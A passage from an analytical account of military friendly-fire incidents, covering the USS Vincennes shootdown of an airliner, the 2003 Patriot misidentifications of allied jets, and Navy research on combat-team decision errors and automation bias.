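*Vincennes* told headquarters that it would fire on an approaching F-14 at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. Headquarters agreed but told Rogers to warn the aircraft first. The crew sent five warnings on the military distress frequency and four on the civil one, and received no answer. Some addressed an "Iranian fighter" or an "Iranian F-14", which an airline pilot would not have taken to mean him. Fogarty judged that the pilots were probably too busy with takeoff and air traffic control to monitor the civil distress frequency.

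That silence was weak evidence of an attack, since a hostile fighter and an airliner with a busy crew would both have been silent. It may have seemed like stronger evidence because an Iranian patrol plane had answered a challenge a few minutes earlier and promised to stay away.

Rogers did not fire at 20 miles. According to General Crist's endorsement, Rogers waited because nobody had detected the radar emissions that would have helped confirm that the aircraft was a fighter.

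**The reported dive.** Up to about 15 miles, at 10:23:45, Rogers received correct ranges and altitudes. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who kept the air picture up to date, began to report that the aircraft was descending. Other operators also came to believe that it was diving and speeding up. The system recorded the opposite:

| Distance from *Vincennes* | Recorded altitude |
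|---|---|
| 34 miles | 6,160 feet |
| 16 miles | 11,230 feet |
| 12 miles | 12,370 feet |
| 10 miles | 12,950 feet |
| 8 miles (missile impact) | 13,500 feet |

Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24:05, 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later and destroyed the airliner at 10:24:43. Fogarty calculated that Rogers had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

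Rogers was attending to the gunboats for much of that time. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to bring the other to bear threw books and loose equipment onto the floor. The strain affected the crew. Console records show that one operator pressed the button requesting a missile guidance radar more than 20 times while an inexperienced officer struggled to complete the steps that would authorize it.

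### What Aegis did and did not know

Aegis correctly measured the aircraft's position, speed, course and altitude and recorded its Mode 3 code, but it did not identify the aircraft as civilian. People entered the track's two labels, "unknown assumed enemy" and "F-14", and Aegis displayed them. Some popular accounts wrongly say that Aegis identified an airliner and the crew refused to believe it.

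Fogarty found that if Rogers had relied on his combat system's information alone, he "might not have engaged". That information would have ruled out the reported Mode 2 reply and dive, but Rogers would still have faced an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield flying toward his ship during combat.

The large screens also made the dive harder to disprove. They could show an aircraft's position, course and speed, but not its altitude in real time. To see that, an officer had to look at a small character readout on his own console. Rogers usually left the readout to operators better trained to use it, and his air-warfare adviser did not check the one directly in front of him.

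*Vincennes* is therefore a poor example of automation bias, although the Mode 2 error has some of its features. The identification supervisor treated a real machine output as proof, although his main console showed only Mode 3. But by Fogarty's account, the output was a correct reply that the supervisor attributed to the wrong aircraft. Once the aircraft had been labeled an F-14, the crew had a scenario in mind, and the later errors were all consistent with it.

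### Where "scenario fulfillment" came from

The Navy psychiatrist and physiologist who advised Fogarty arrived only after the hearings had closed. Drawing on their analysis, Fogarty wrote in his opinions on psychological factors that, after the Mode 2 report, the coordinator apparently altered the information he passed on in "an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". He added the term "scenario fulfillment" in brackets.

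Fogarty was tentative about this explanation, writing that stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion "may have played a major role". The medical officers offered an expert interpretation of one event and could not test it. Elsewhere in the same opinions, Fogarty offered a simpler explanation that accounts of the case often leave out.

The coordinator may have read out only ranges, which listeners took for altitudes, or he may have confused range with altitude on his readout. The reported numbers closely fit a mix-up of this kind. Crist described a reported descent of 1,000 feet per mile, which is the rate a person would get by reading miles as thousands of feet. The coordinator also recalled the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away.

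This mistake, reading range as altitude, also weakens the usual argument for scenario fulfillment, which is that the errors all made the aircraft seem more threatening. An approaching aircraft's range always falls, so anyone who makes the mistake will report a dive, whether or not he fears an attack.

In the 1990s, Nancy Roberts and Kristen Dotterway proposed another cause, a reassigned track number. *Vincennes* first gave the airliner the track number 4474, while the nearby frigate USS *Sides* called it 4131. The ships' data link recognized the two tracks as one aircraft and kept 4131. In their account, someone on *Vincennes* later asked about 4474 and received data on a different aircraft, which really was descending.

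At about 10:21, track number 4474 came back into use when HMS *Manchester*, a British warship, joined the data link and transmitted it as the number of a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away. At about 10:22, an operator on *Vincennes* selected that track for five seconds. The strike aircraft was flying at 448 knots. Some of the crew later recalled the airliner flying at 445 or 450 knots, but its speed was about 380.

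Fogarty found that no "track crossover" had occurred, meaning that the number 4131 never referred to two aircraft at once. This does not rule out the hypothesis, which concerns the number 4474. Analysts also could not recover what Rogers and his two senior officers had selected on their own consoles.

Timing is a bigger problem for this explanation. The friendly aircraft's track dropped out of *Vincennes*'s system 40 seconds after the operator selected it. Even if he selected it at the end of 10:22, it was gone by about 10:23:40, before Rogers received the first report of a descent. The coordinator also remembered that the airliner's number had changed while the plane was still more than 30 miles away, so he at least should not have been asking for the old number, 4474. That number could still have misled somebody earlier, since two other operators recalled a descent beginning at 20 miles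 or more.

Several men remembered the airliner's altitude as 7,800 feet. Fogarty traced one such memory to the airliner's actual altitude as it fell toward the sea, 33 seconds after the missile hit. The man had probably seen a correct reading but remembered seeing it earlier than he did.

Each rival accounts for a different part of the testimony:

| What operators reported or recalled | What the system recorded | Explanation that fits best |
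|---|---|---|
| 10,000 feet at 10 miles, descending | 12,950 feet, climbing | Range read as altitude |
| 7,800 feet before or at launch | Above 12,000 feet | Memory of the airliner falling after impact |
| About 445 knots | About 380 knots | Possibly the aircraft that had reused number 4474 |
| A turn toward *Montgomery* | A course within a few degrees of 210 | Scenario fulfillment |

 The supposed turn is the hardest item for the rivals to explain. None of them would make an aircraft on a steady course seem to swing toward a ship, though *Vincennes*'s own hard turns might have helped. The recorded bearings suggest that the airliner would have passed a little under four miles to one side. At 10 miles, its track made an angle of about 21 degrees with the line to the ship, and

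10 × sin 21° ≈ 3.6 miles.

*Stark*'s radar operator had predicted that the Mirage would pass about four miles from the ship. *Stark*'s crew interpreted this as a harmless fly-by, while *Vincennes*'s crew interpreted similar geometry as an attack.

Fogarty's list of the voice circuits that the ship recorded does not include the internal command circuit, so the reports of a dive, including the coordinator's, survive only in testimony. Recordings of the outgoing radio warnings do survive, and the altitudes they gave (4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet) matched the system's data. While some of the crew believed that the aircraft was diving, the man sending the last military warning correctly gave its speed as 385 knots. The ship's report to headquarters the same day described the aircraft as descending, at 7,800 feet and 445 knots, so the false belief was not invented for the hearings.

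The most plausible reading combines the explanations. An ordinary slip could have produced the first report of a dive, and the crew's conviction that they faced an F-14 would explain why nobody questioned it. The term "scenario fulfillment" usually implies a stronger claim, that fear changes what a person sees on the screen. The evidence is consistent with that claim but can be explained without it.

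### Whether the errors mattered

Crowe thought the errors had not decided the outcome. Without the F-14 label, he argued, the track would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. A missing Mode 2 reply would have proved little, since Iranian fighters that threatened American ships in April had sent no IFF replies at all. He found the altitude error the most puzzling of the mistakes but doubted that it was decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still have attacked. He gave more weight to the fact that Rogers was already in a fight, had an unidentified aircraft closing on him and had almost no time.

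Crist disagreed about the altitude, writing that the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty's own findings partly support him, because they describe altitude as one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent. Rogers had also held his fire at 20 miles, when he already knew that the aircraft had been labeled an F-14 and had not answered warnings. Before he decided to fire, the aircraft came within range to attack and he heard that it was diving. Either could have led him to fire, and his testimony that the altitude was one piece of information among many doesn't show which did.

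The captain of *Sides* also heard *Vincennes* call the aircraft an F-14, but he noted its altitude of about 11,000 feet, judged that it was no threat and turned his attention to the patrol plane. He cited past experience, the aircraft's course relative to his ship, its lack of radar emissions and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. Some of his crew had identified it as a commercial flight. But *Sides* was about 18 miles from *Vincennes* and was not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was not heading toward it. His judgment shows that a trained officer could reach the right answer from similar data, but it does not establish that Rogers could have done so under the conditions he faced on *Vincennes*.

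Psychologists gave the errors more weight. Several, including Richard Nisbett and Robert Helmreich, testified to the House Armed Services Committee in October 1988 that existing research on expectation, stress and teamwork could have helped prevent the shootdown. Crowe himself recommended better displays and said that senior officers should confirm a report that arrives just before firing, such as one that an aircraft is descending. These recommendations are hard to reconcile with the view that the error made no difference.

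The inquiry's findings ended no one's career on *Vincennes*. Fogarty found no negligence or culpable conduct. Crist had issued one administrative censure, which the Secretary of Defense ordered withdrawn, according to the U.S. Department of Defense papers. A year after the Navy punished two officers on *Stark* for failing to treat an aircraft as a threat, its superiors accepted that Rogers had acted reasonably in treating a harmless aircraft as one.

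## Army and British investigations: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot software misidentified a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 as incoming missiles, and Patriot batteries shot both down, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his jet. The shootdowns test automation bias better than the *Stark* and *Vincennes* cases do, because the Patriot system gave its crews a false output, while the systems on both ships had tracked the aircraft correctly.

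The public evidence is thinner, however. The Army's own board of inquiry remains secret, and so does the full report of the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) is the most detailed public account of the F/A-18 shootdown. It is a television report by a journalist who had been embedded with the battalion but left before the shootdown happened, and who relied on unnamed sources. They told him that none of the battalion's data recorders had been working, so investigators had nothing like the *Vincennes* tapes.

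According to the summary released by the Defense Science Board (2005), the Patriot batteries were in Iraq and Kuwait to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. They therefore had reason to act against an object that the software classified as a missile, but not against an unknown aircraft.

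### The Tornado, 23 March

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time. The pilot had just begun his descent and was at about 18,000 feet when the missile struck. A Royal Air Force board investigated, and the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes its findings.

Patriot's software recognizes hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many models available worldwide, and a jet descending toward its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected what Iraq was known to have. The crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at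 them. They sent an IFF query, got no answer and fired. The board found that the crew had complied with their self-defense rules.

The Tornado did not reply because its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit might not display. The encrypted Mode 4 had passed a ground crew test before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that the jet replied to any query during its mission. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the system from labelling the jet a missile. The battery could also have queried Mode 1, the unencrypted code that every coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor. The missing codes may have made no difference, since a power failure that disabled the whole transponder would have disabled Mode 1 too.

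Missiles never reply, so the weight the crew should have given a missing reply depends on how often friendly aircraft also fail to reply. If one friendly jet in 100 fails to reply, a missing reply multiplies the odds of a missile by 100, but if one in five does, it multiplies them by only five. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises. The software had already used the missing reply in choosing the label, so any crew member who took it as separate confirmation was counting the same evidence twice.

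The crew's other check was to ask someone else, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighboring battery. They could not see the wider air picture, which the board thought would probably have helped them recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The crew could also have waited, and the board judged that the software would probably then have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, though waiting is frightening for a crew who believe a missile is heading for their radar.

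Sources disagree on how long the crew had to decide. The British board put the time at about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, put it at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, perhaps the whole time the symbol was on the screen and the time left after the crew had finished their steps, but neither source explains its figure.

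The firing mode is also uncertain. The British board wrote that the crew launched the missile, which suggests that the system required their approval to fire. The Defense Science Board described Patriot's operating protocol in the war as largely automatic, which suggests that it didn't. Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that after the shootdown, batteries put their launchers on standby so that the system could "remain in automatic engagement mode" without firing. The word "remain" implies that automatic mode was already in use, but it doesn't prove that this battery was using it.

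### The F-16, 24 March

The next day a Patriot radar locked on to an F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar and hurt nobody, according to the US Central Command statement in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board wrote that the attackers believed the battery belonged to the enemy.

In this incident, the F-16 pilot made the mistaken identification that led to the attack. The jet's equipment apparently warned him correctly that a radar was tracking it, and he misjudged whose radar it was. Pilots had reason to be nervous. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth, who reports that many allied pilots feared Patriot more than any Iraqi missile, and that some had to maneuver hard and make frantic calls to radar planes to get a battery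 to break its lock. The Air Force maintained that this pilot did not know he was shooting at a Patriot.

Much less is public about the battery. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reported that its crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, nobody was at the console to check anything. No official source confirms this, and no public account establishes how the software had labeled the F-16. The incident shows that allied forces were misidentifying one another, but it is poor evidence about how Patriot crews respond to the software's labels.

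### The F/A-18, 2 April

Shortly after midnight on 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying south from a bombing mission over Baghdad. According to the research organization CNA (2018), an E-3 radar plane was tracking both jets and reporting them as friendly. Patriot was tracking them too, but it classified them as unknown and did not link its tracks to the E-3's. Planners had not set up return corridors, which are fixed routes that would have marked the jets as probably friendly by position alone. The Patriot software then classified one jet, flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, as a ballistic missile that would land inside the area the battery was defending.

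*Machine Failing* (2024) explains that when several Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false missile trajectory, or "ghost track". This was a different fault from the one that led to the Tornado shootdown. Hawley believes that the battery fired at a ghost track. In his account, there was no missile to hit, so when the interceptor neared the predicted spot and switched on its own seeker, it found White's jet. CNA instead describes the jet itself as misclassified. The two accounts are similar, because a ghost track produced by tracking a jet would presumably appear near it. But a crew checking the target's speed might have seen a missile's speed if the target was a ghost track, whereas they should have seen a jet's speed if it was a mislabeled jet.

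The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported on the summary that Central Command released of its investigation. One battery told the battalion's command center that it had detected a missile, and the center accepted that identification. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also saw a missile and concluded that it was heading toward its position. The reports made all three crews "increasingly confident" that they were seeing the same threat. Such agreement should count as evidence only if the sources can fail independently, and two Patriot radars might have been interfering with each other.

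The battalion's tactical director then gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare and either did not know, or forgot under pressure, that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Automatic mode had no effect while the launchers were on standby, but the system fired once a launcher was ready. According to CNA, the launch came a few seconds after the order.

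The Washington Post reported a harsher version from Central Command, in which the command center ordered the launch of two missiles. That sounds like a deliberate decision to shoot, but Hawley, CNA and Riggs's sources all describe an order to make the launchers ready. Central Command probably confused that order with the launch that resulted.

The operators could have looked at the E-3's report or opened a console tab called track amplification data, which Riggs's sources said would show whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft. CNA found that the operator did not examine the track's data before giving the order and had not been monitoring the available information. According to Riggs, the missiles were in the air before anyone could check.

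The Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this an obvious case of hindsight bias. A Central Command spokeswoman later told the Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Two in eleven

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the invasion, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The share involving friendly aircraft, 18%, alarmed the Army, but it is weak evidence of how reliable Patriot or its crews were. If the 11 engagements are treated as independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 2% to 52%. The engagements were not really independent, however, since every battery used similar software and training in the same few weeks.

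The percentage also depends on how many missiles Iraq happened to launch. If Iraq had sent ten times as many and the batteries had engaged all 90, the same two shootdowns would have been about 2% of engagements. Other denominators give very different impressions:

| What is counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two shootdowns | 11 engagements by US units | 18% |
| Three friendly-fire incidents, including the F-16 (the count in *Machine Failing*) | 12 engagements | 25% |
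| Two shootdowns | About 41,000 allied sorties | About 1 in 20,000 |
| Two shootdowns | About 2.5 million pairings of a sortie with a battery | Less than 1 in a million |

The last row multiplies 41,000 sorties by the roughly 60 batteries in the war, which exaggerates the exposure because not every battery could have detected every flight. At one fatal error per million pairings of a sortie and a battery, the expected number of shootdowns is 2.5. This illustrates the Defense Science Board's warning that even a very unlikely failure could kill friendly aircrews in a war this size.

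The board set the nine missile engagements against the 41,000 sorties and put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the software recognized every one of those nine missiles and mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000. It would have produced about four false missile labels, and

4 ÷ (9 + 4) ≈ 31%

of its missile labels would have been wrong. Software that handles 99.99% of friendly flights correctly can therefore still be a bad guide to whether a particular missile symbol is real. The Defense Science Board thought that Patriot's automatic protocol suited a heavy missile attack, in which most objects on the screen would be hostile. In Iraq nearly everything was friendly.

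None of these rates measures automation bias. Measuring it would require knowing how many false labels the crews saw and how many they acted on. Riggs reported that Patriot radars displayed hundreds of false missile tracks. If that is even roughly right, crews held their fire on nearly all of them, although many appeared before the invasion, when crews had less reason to expect an attack.

Patriot did well at its main task, missile defense. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and no attacking missile caused casualties or damage among coalition forces. Crews who had heard about these results would have had good reason to trust the system against real missiles, but they had much less evidence about how it handled jets.

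### What the inquiries blamed

The British board listed eight contributory factors, and only one, firing doctrine and training, concerned how the Patriot crew had learned to behave. The others included the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the missing links and codes, the Tornado's IFF, and a return route planned without regard to where the Patriots were. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause.

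The Defense Science Board named three shortfalls: the Mode 4 system for identifying friendly aircraft, poor data sharing between air defense systems, and Patriot's automatic operation. The board described a battery on the battlefield as "very much alone", with a sometimes weak link to headquarters. It cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed.

The Army's human-factors study began with a question from Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss. In 2004 he asked John Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory how the service had ended up in this position. In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley recalls that Vane was worried about a "lack of vigilance" among crews and an "unwarranted trust in automation". In the 2007 report, Hawley gives the second phrase as "absolute trust in automation".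 Vane was expressing a suspicion before the team had started work, though later accounts often present his words as a finding.

Hawley's team spent the summer and fall of 2004 reading the boards' documents, interviewing people at Fort Bliss and watching crews train. Vane did not want another analysis of the two engagements, so the team looked more generally at what had led the Army to them. Its account starts with designers who automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators. A series of operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but developers never fully fixed the problem and training did not warn crews about it. After the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot seemed to have done well against Iraqi Scud missiles, the Army came to trust the system. Crews practiced what the Army board called "rote drills", and personnel managers put inexperienced soldiers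 in key positions. Hawley concluded that the result was automation bias among operators at the console.

Hawley had warned the Army about the same problems in a 1992 working paper. That earlier prediction supports the theory, but it also means he already had an explanation in mind when he examined the evidence.

All three investigations reported that the Army trained crews to trust the system, but they probably drew on much of the same evidence, which makes their agreement less significant. British and American investigators shared information, and the Defense Science Board heard briefings on the Army's inquiries. The wording also overlaps. The British board wrote that crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and Hawley quotes nearly the same phrase, with "without question" added, in describing Patriot's culture.

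*Machine Failing* places the blame further back, on the way the Pentagon buys software. Contractors settled the design early, and soldiers tried it only near the end, when changes were too expensive. Hawley largely agrees. The buying process explains why the labels were unreliable and why the fault persisted after tests had exposed it, but not why one crew fired on a false label and another did not.

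### Bias or obedience

The Tornado shootdown fits the definition of automation bias poorly. The system's label, the flight path and the silent IFF all pointed to a missile, and the evidence that it was not a missile was at a headquarters the crew could barely reach. According to the British account, the crew's main failing was firing without waiting, which the Army had trained them to do.

The F/A-18 case fits automation bias better, because contrary evidence was available and nobody looked at it. It resembles the weak form of the bias, though the operators were mainly trying to save seconds rather than effort. But if Hawley is right about what the director ordered, the launch came from a misunderstanding of the firing mode. A director who doubted the label but wanted to be ready in case it was true might have given the same order.

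The Army had itself asked operators to defer to the machine. A soldier who fires on a missile symbol because the drill requires it may have no opinion about the software. To distinguish automation bias from obedience, investigators would need evidence of what the operators privately thought of the missile label, and the public record has almost none.

Riggs reported that before the invasion he was in the battalion's operations center when soldiers were watching the symbol of an incoming missile, and an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting at them not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy jet. The crews knew that the software produced false missile tracks, but they struggled to tell them from real ones. Riggs's sources said that on the night White died, the symbol looked unlike any false track soldiers had seen before.

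About 100 miles to the south that night, another crew in the battalion, Alpha Battery, saw the second F/A-18 change from an unknown to a ballistic missile on its screen. The crew had orders to launch, but it was farther back and had more time, so the officers studied the flight data and did not fire. The next day, the battery that had shot down White's jet saw 15 missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with headquarters and had the authority to shoot, but its crew did not trust the system and held fire.

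If these accounts are accurate, obedience can't be the whole explanation, since Alpha's officers disobeyed, and the crews didn't trust Patriot blindly. Having time to check seems to have mattered a great deal, as did recent experience of a false label. But both accounts rely on unnamed soldiers with a reason to present their units well, and Riggs's sources got at least one detail wrong elsewhere, describing the Tornado's symbol as a cruise missile.

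The case for bias is stronger for the Army as an institution than for the two crews, whose thoughts nobody recorded. The Army's tests had shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but it kept telling crews to trust the system. Kahn and colleagues therefore treat Patriot as a case of bias in organizational policies and procedures. This interpretation places the error with people who had years to check the system.

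### An automatic system with people in it

Hawley's best-known conclusion is that an automated weapon in the hands of a badly trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system". In 2011 he wrote only that poor training and extensive automation "can result in" such a system, but by 2017 he was stating it as a rule.

An operator improves on the machine only by catching some of its errors, which requires telling false labels from true ones. A crew that has practiced the steps of an engagement, but never practiced judging whether the target is real, will approve whatever appears. Hawley writes that nominal human control may in practice amount to "a warm body" at the console.

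Hawley's evidence is the two shootdowns, the Army board's criticism of training, and his more than 35 years of working with Patriot and other air defense systems. He also cites a later operational test of new Patriot software, in which crews completed their training events without reaching the required standard, and mistaken engagements like those of 2003 were still common. His experience is substantial, and the later test matters because it could have contradicted his prediction. But nobody compared well-trained and badly trained crews on the same false tracks, and the test unit was also using new software and a new command arrangement. Hawley is no longer sure what adequate training for this job would be.

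Information may also account for results credited to training. The British board considered the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado "fully trained", though for generic threats and not for false alarms. A more expert crew might have known that a descending jet could look like an anti-radiation missile, and waited. But it would still have had no transponder reply from the jet, no Mode 1 codes and a borrowed radio link. Alpha Battery's soldiers, who belonged to the same battalion as the crew that killed White and had presumably trained to much the same standard, overruled the machine when they had time to look at the data.

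## Crew studies: how an error spreads through a combat team

Before White's jet was shot down in 2003, three Patriot crews had grown more confident because each heard the others report the same missile. A warship's crew is at least as vulnerable to this effect because its members sit in one room, talk over shared headset circuits and must combine what many consoles show into a single account of what is in the air.

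### One picture from many consoles

Nobody in a combat information center sees all the data. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, describes a six-person air defense team. The identification supervisor knows how a transponder has replied, and the electronic warfare supervisor knows which radars are transmitting. The captain gets most of his information from other people.

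Much of the captain's information reaches him through the tactical action officer. In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) recorded experienced officers in a simulator. About 40% of the messages were between the captain and the tactical action officer, and another 35% were between the tactical action officer and the rest of the team. Roughly one message in five was a clarification, such as asking which track a colleague meant or correcting an altitude. Crews therefore spend a good deal of effort correcting their picture of the situation, but they correct only the errors that somebody notices.

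When people pass on a report by speech, its source also gets lost. Suppose an operator sees a transponder code and says "possible F-14". A colleague types "F-14" beside the track, without the "possible". A third person reads the screen and uses the name in a radio warning, which a fourth overhears. Nobody can tell from the label who made the identification or on what evidence, and an officer who asks around will hear several people confirm it. Something close to this happened on *Vincennes*.

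Teams also make memory errors. In earlier tests that Morrison and colleagues summarize, teams confused track 7003 with track 7033, recalled climbing aircraft as descending, and attributed one aircraft's actions to another. Some kept their first view of a threat for the whole scenario, regardless of later information. Morrison and colleagues don't report how often these errors occurred. Still, experienced officers made them in a simulator, where nobody was in danger, so the altitude mistake on *Vincennes* looks less strange than it did in 1988.

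### Four reports or one

Suppose an officer thinks an aircraft is as likely to be hostile as harmless. Four operators then report that it is descending, and each report is twice as likely if the aircraft is hostile. If all four read their own instruments and their errors are unrelated, the odds grow by a factor of

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16,

which makes a hostile aircraft 94% likely. But if one operator read an instrument and the other three repeated what they had heard, the odds only double, to 2 to 1, or 67%. The three would have repeated the report whether it was right or wrong, so they add nothing. Over a headset the two situations can sound identical.

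Several watchstanders on *Vincennes* believed that the airliner was descending, although it was climbing the whole time. Their agreement makes the belief seem better founded than it was. If each man had a 1 in 20 chance of misreading a climb as a descent, four men would all make that mistake independently about once in 160,000 such encounters. One man would make it once in 20, and the others could then pick it up by believing him. When several people agree on something false, they probably got it from the same source. The obvious candidate here is the tactical information coordinator, who was calling out that the aircraft was descending.

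Scenario fulfillment could have had a similar effect if each man misread his own screen the same way. The men may also have influenced one another's memories before they testified. The surviving recordings do not show which of these happened, but in any of these cases Captain Rogers should have given several reports of a dive roughly the weight of one, or less.

The arithmetic also helps explain why a lone dissenter gets overruled. The officer who told Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial had looked at its altitude himself. Many more people called it an F-14, but they may have relied on one misattributed transponder reply and perhaps an unconfirmed report from the intelligence room. A captain who counts opinions will side with the majority, but a fresh altitude reading is better evidence than any number of repetitions. A captain can get one by asking who is looking at the altitude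 right now, and Rogers had 20 to 30 seconds in which to ask.

### How naval officers reach decisions

The *Stark* and *Vincennes* incidents led the Office of Naval Research to start a program on tactical decision making under stress, known as TADMUS. According to Johnston and Paris, who worked on it at a Navy training laboratory, the program was meant to find training and design principles that would reduce decision errors. Researchers first had to find out how officers make decisions.

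*Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center* describes interviews with 31 experienced Aegis personnel about 14 real incidents. The interviewers took each person back through an incident and identified 183 decisions in all, 103 of which concerned what was happening rather than what to do. When officers chose an action, they recognized a suitable one 95% of the time. Kaempf, Klein and colleagues brought this line of work to a wider audience of human-factors researchers in *Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments* (1996).

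Officers assessed the situation in two ways. In feature matching, they compared an aircraft's speed, height, origin and emissions with types they knew. In story building, they built an explanation for facts that fit no familiar type. Morrison and colleagues cite a count in which feature matching accounted for 87% of the exchanges about the situation and story building for 12%.

A captain matches features that other people report to him, so one wrong feature can produce a wrong match. A preplanned response then follows, usually without anyone comparing firing with waiting. Because officers mostly skip that comparison, making sure the reported features are right would be better than teaching officers to weigh their options more carefully.

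The percentages deserve some caution because the interviewers' method came from research on recognition, so they were likely to find recognition. Klein (2008) recalls that several groups studying decisions in the field had already reached similar conclusions. The officers' accounts also rest on memory, as the fire commanders' did. But the basic finding is plausible, since a crew with five minutes has little time to do anything else.

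### The TADMUS experiments

Morrison and colleagues built a prototype display for the captain and the tactical action officer. They wanted it to present data the ship already had and leave the decisions to people. One panel plotted each aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship, with its past path, so that an officer could see a climb without remembering a series of numbers. Another listed the evidence for and against the current identification, along with the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept it. A later version added an arrow next to the altitude to show whether it was rising or falling.

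Eight expert teams tried the first version. Each team ran two scenarios with the prototype alongside its usual displays and two without it, and the researchers varied the order. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous aircraft and little time. The results were mostly good:

| Measure | Effect of the prototype |
|---|---|
| Identifying the contacts that mattered | Better at the early and middle checks; no difference late in the scenario |
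| Timely defensive action against imminent threats | More frequent |
| Warning aircraft or illuminating them with radar | No difference |
| Messages passing on sensor data | Fewer |
| Who talked to whom | Unchanged |

Officers also tended to refer to tracks more precisely with the prototype, and their teams more often asked which track an ambiguous order meant. This difference was not statistically significant, but such questions are useful because they stop an error before others repeat it.

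Morrison and colleagues scored whether teams defended themselves in time, but they did not report how often teams fired on harmless aircraft, which is the most important measure for the *Vincennes* problem. The evidence that the prototype would prevent such mistakes is that officers rated it highly for that purpose. With eight teams, the researchers also could not tell which of its panels helped. The defensive-action scores came from a modified version of a rating scale, and Johnston and colleagues later acknowledged that getting raters to agree on the original scale had been a major challenge.

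Johnston and Paris list several kinds of training that improved performance in TADMUS experiments, including practice under stress, team leader training and critical thinking training. The full set took about twelve and a half hours, which was too long for a busy Navy school, so Johnston and colleagues cut it to five and a half hours for the program's last experiment.

Students took a two-and-a-half-hour computer course on decision making and a half-hour workshop on teamwork, then spent two and a half hours in a simulator. After the first scenario, an instructor replayed it on the new display, pausing at difficult moments so that the team could compare what it had believed with what the aircraft had done. The team then reviewed its teamwork. After a second scenario, the student playing the captain led the review. Observers scored information exchange, communication, leadership and "supporting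 behavior", which covers helping and correcting teammates.

The plan was to compare eight six-person teams that had both the training and the display with eight that had neither. All the students were experienced officers, and each team would face four half-hour scenarios set in the Persian Gulf. When Johnston and colleagues described the work in June 1999, four teams had finished.

Even a large difference between the two groups would not have shown whether the training or the display caused it. Five earlier teams had used the display without the training, mainly to test the procedure, and the researchers hoped that comparing their teamwork with the others' would help separate the two effects. The trained teams also spent two days on the experiment, while the control teams spent one. The design could test whether the training and display together worked in a simulator, but not whether a crew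 would still correct its captain years later in its first combat.

### Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

USS *Gettysburg*, a cruiser of the same class as *Vincennes*, was involved in a hard case of that sort. It was in charge of air defense for the ships around the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*, which had entered the Red Sea to fight the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement attacking ships from Yemen. On the evening of 21 December, about a week after the carrier arrived, its jets struck Houthi targets for the first time. The Houthis responded sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. According to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*, the ships shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones. *Gettysburg*'s crew was therefore right to expect missiles.

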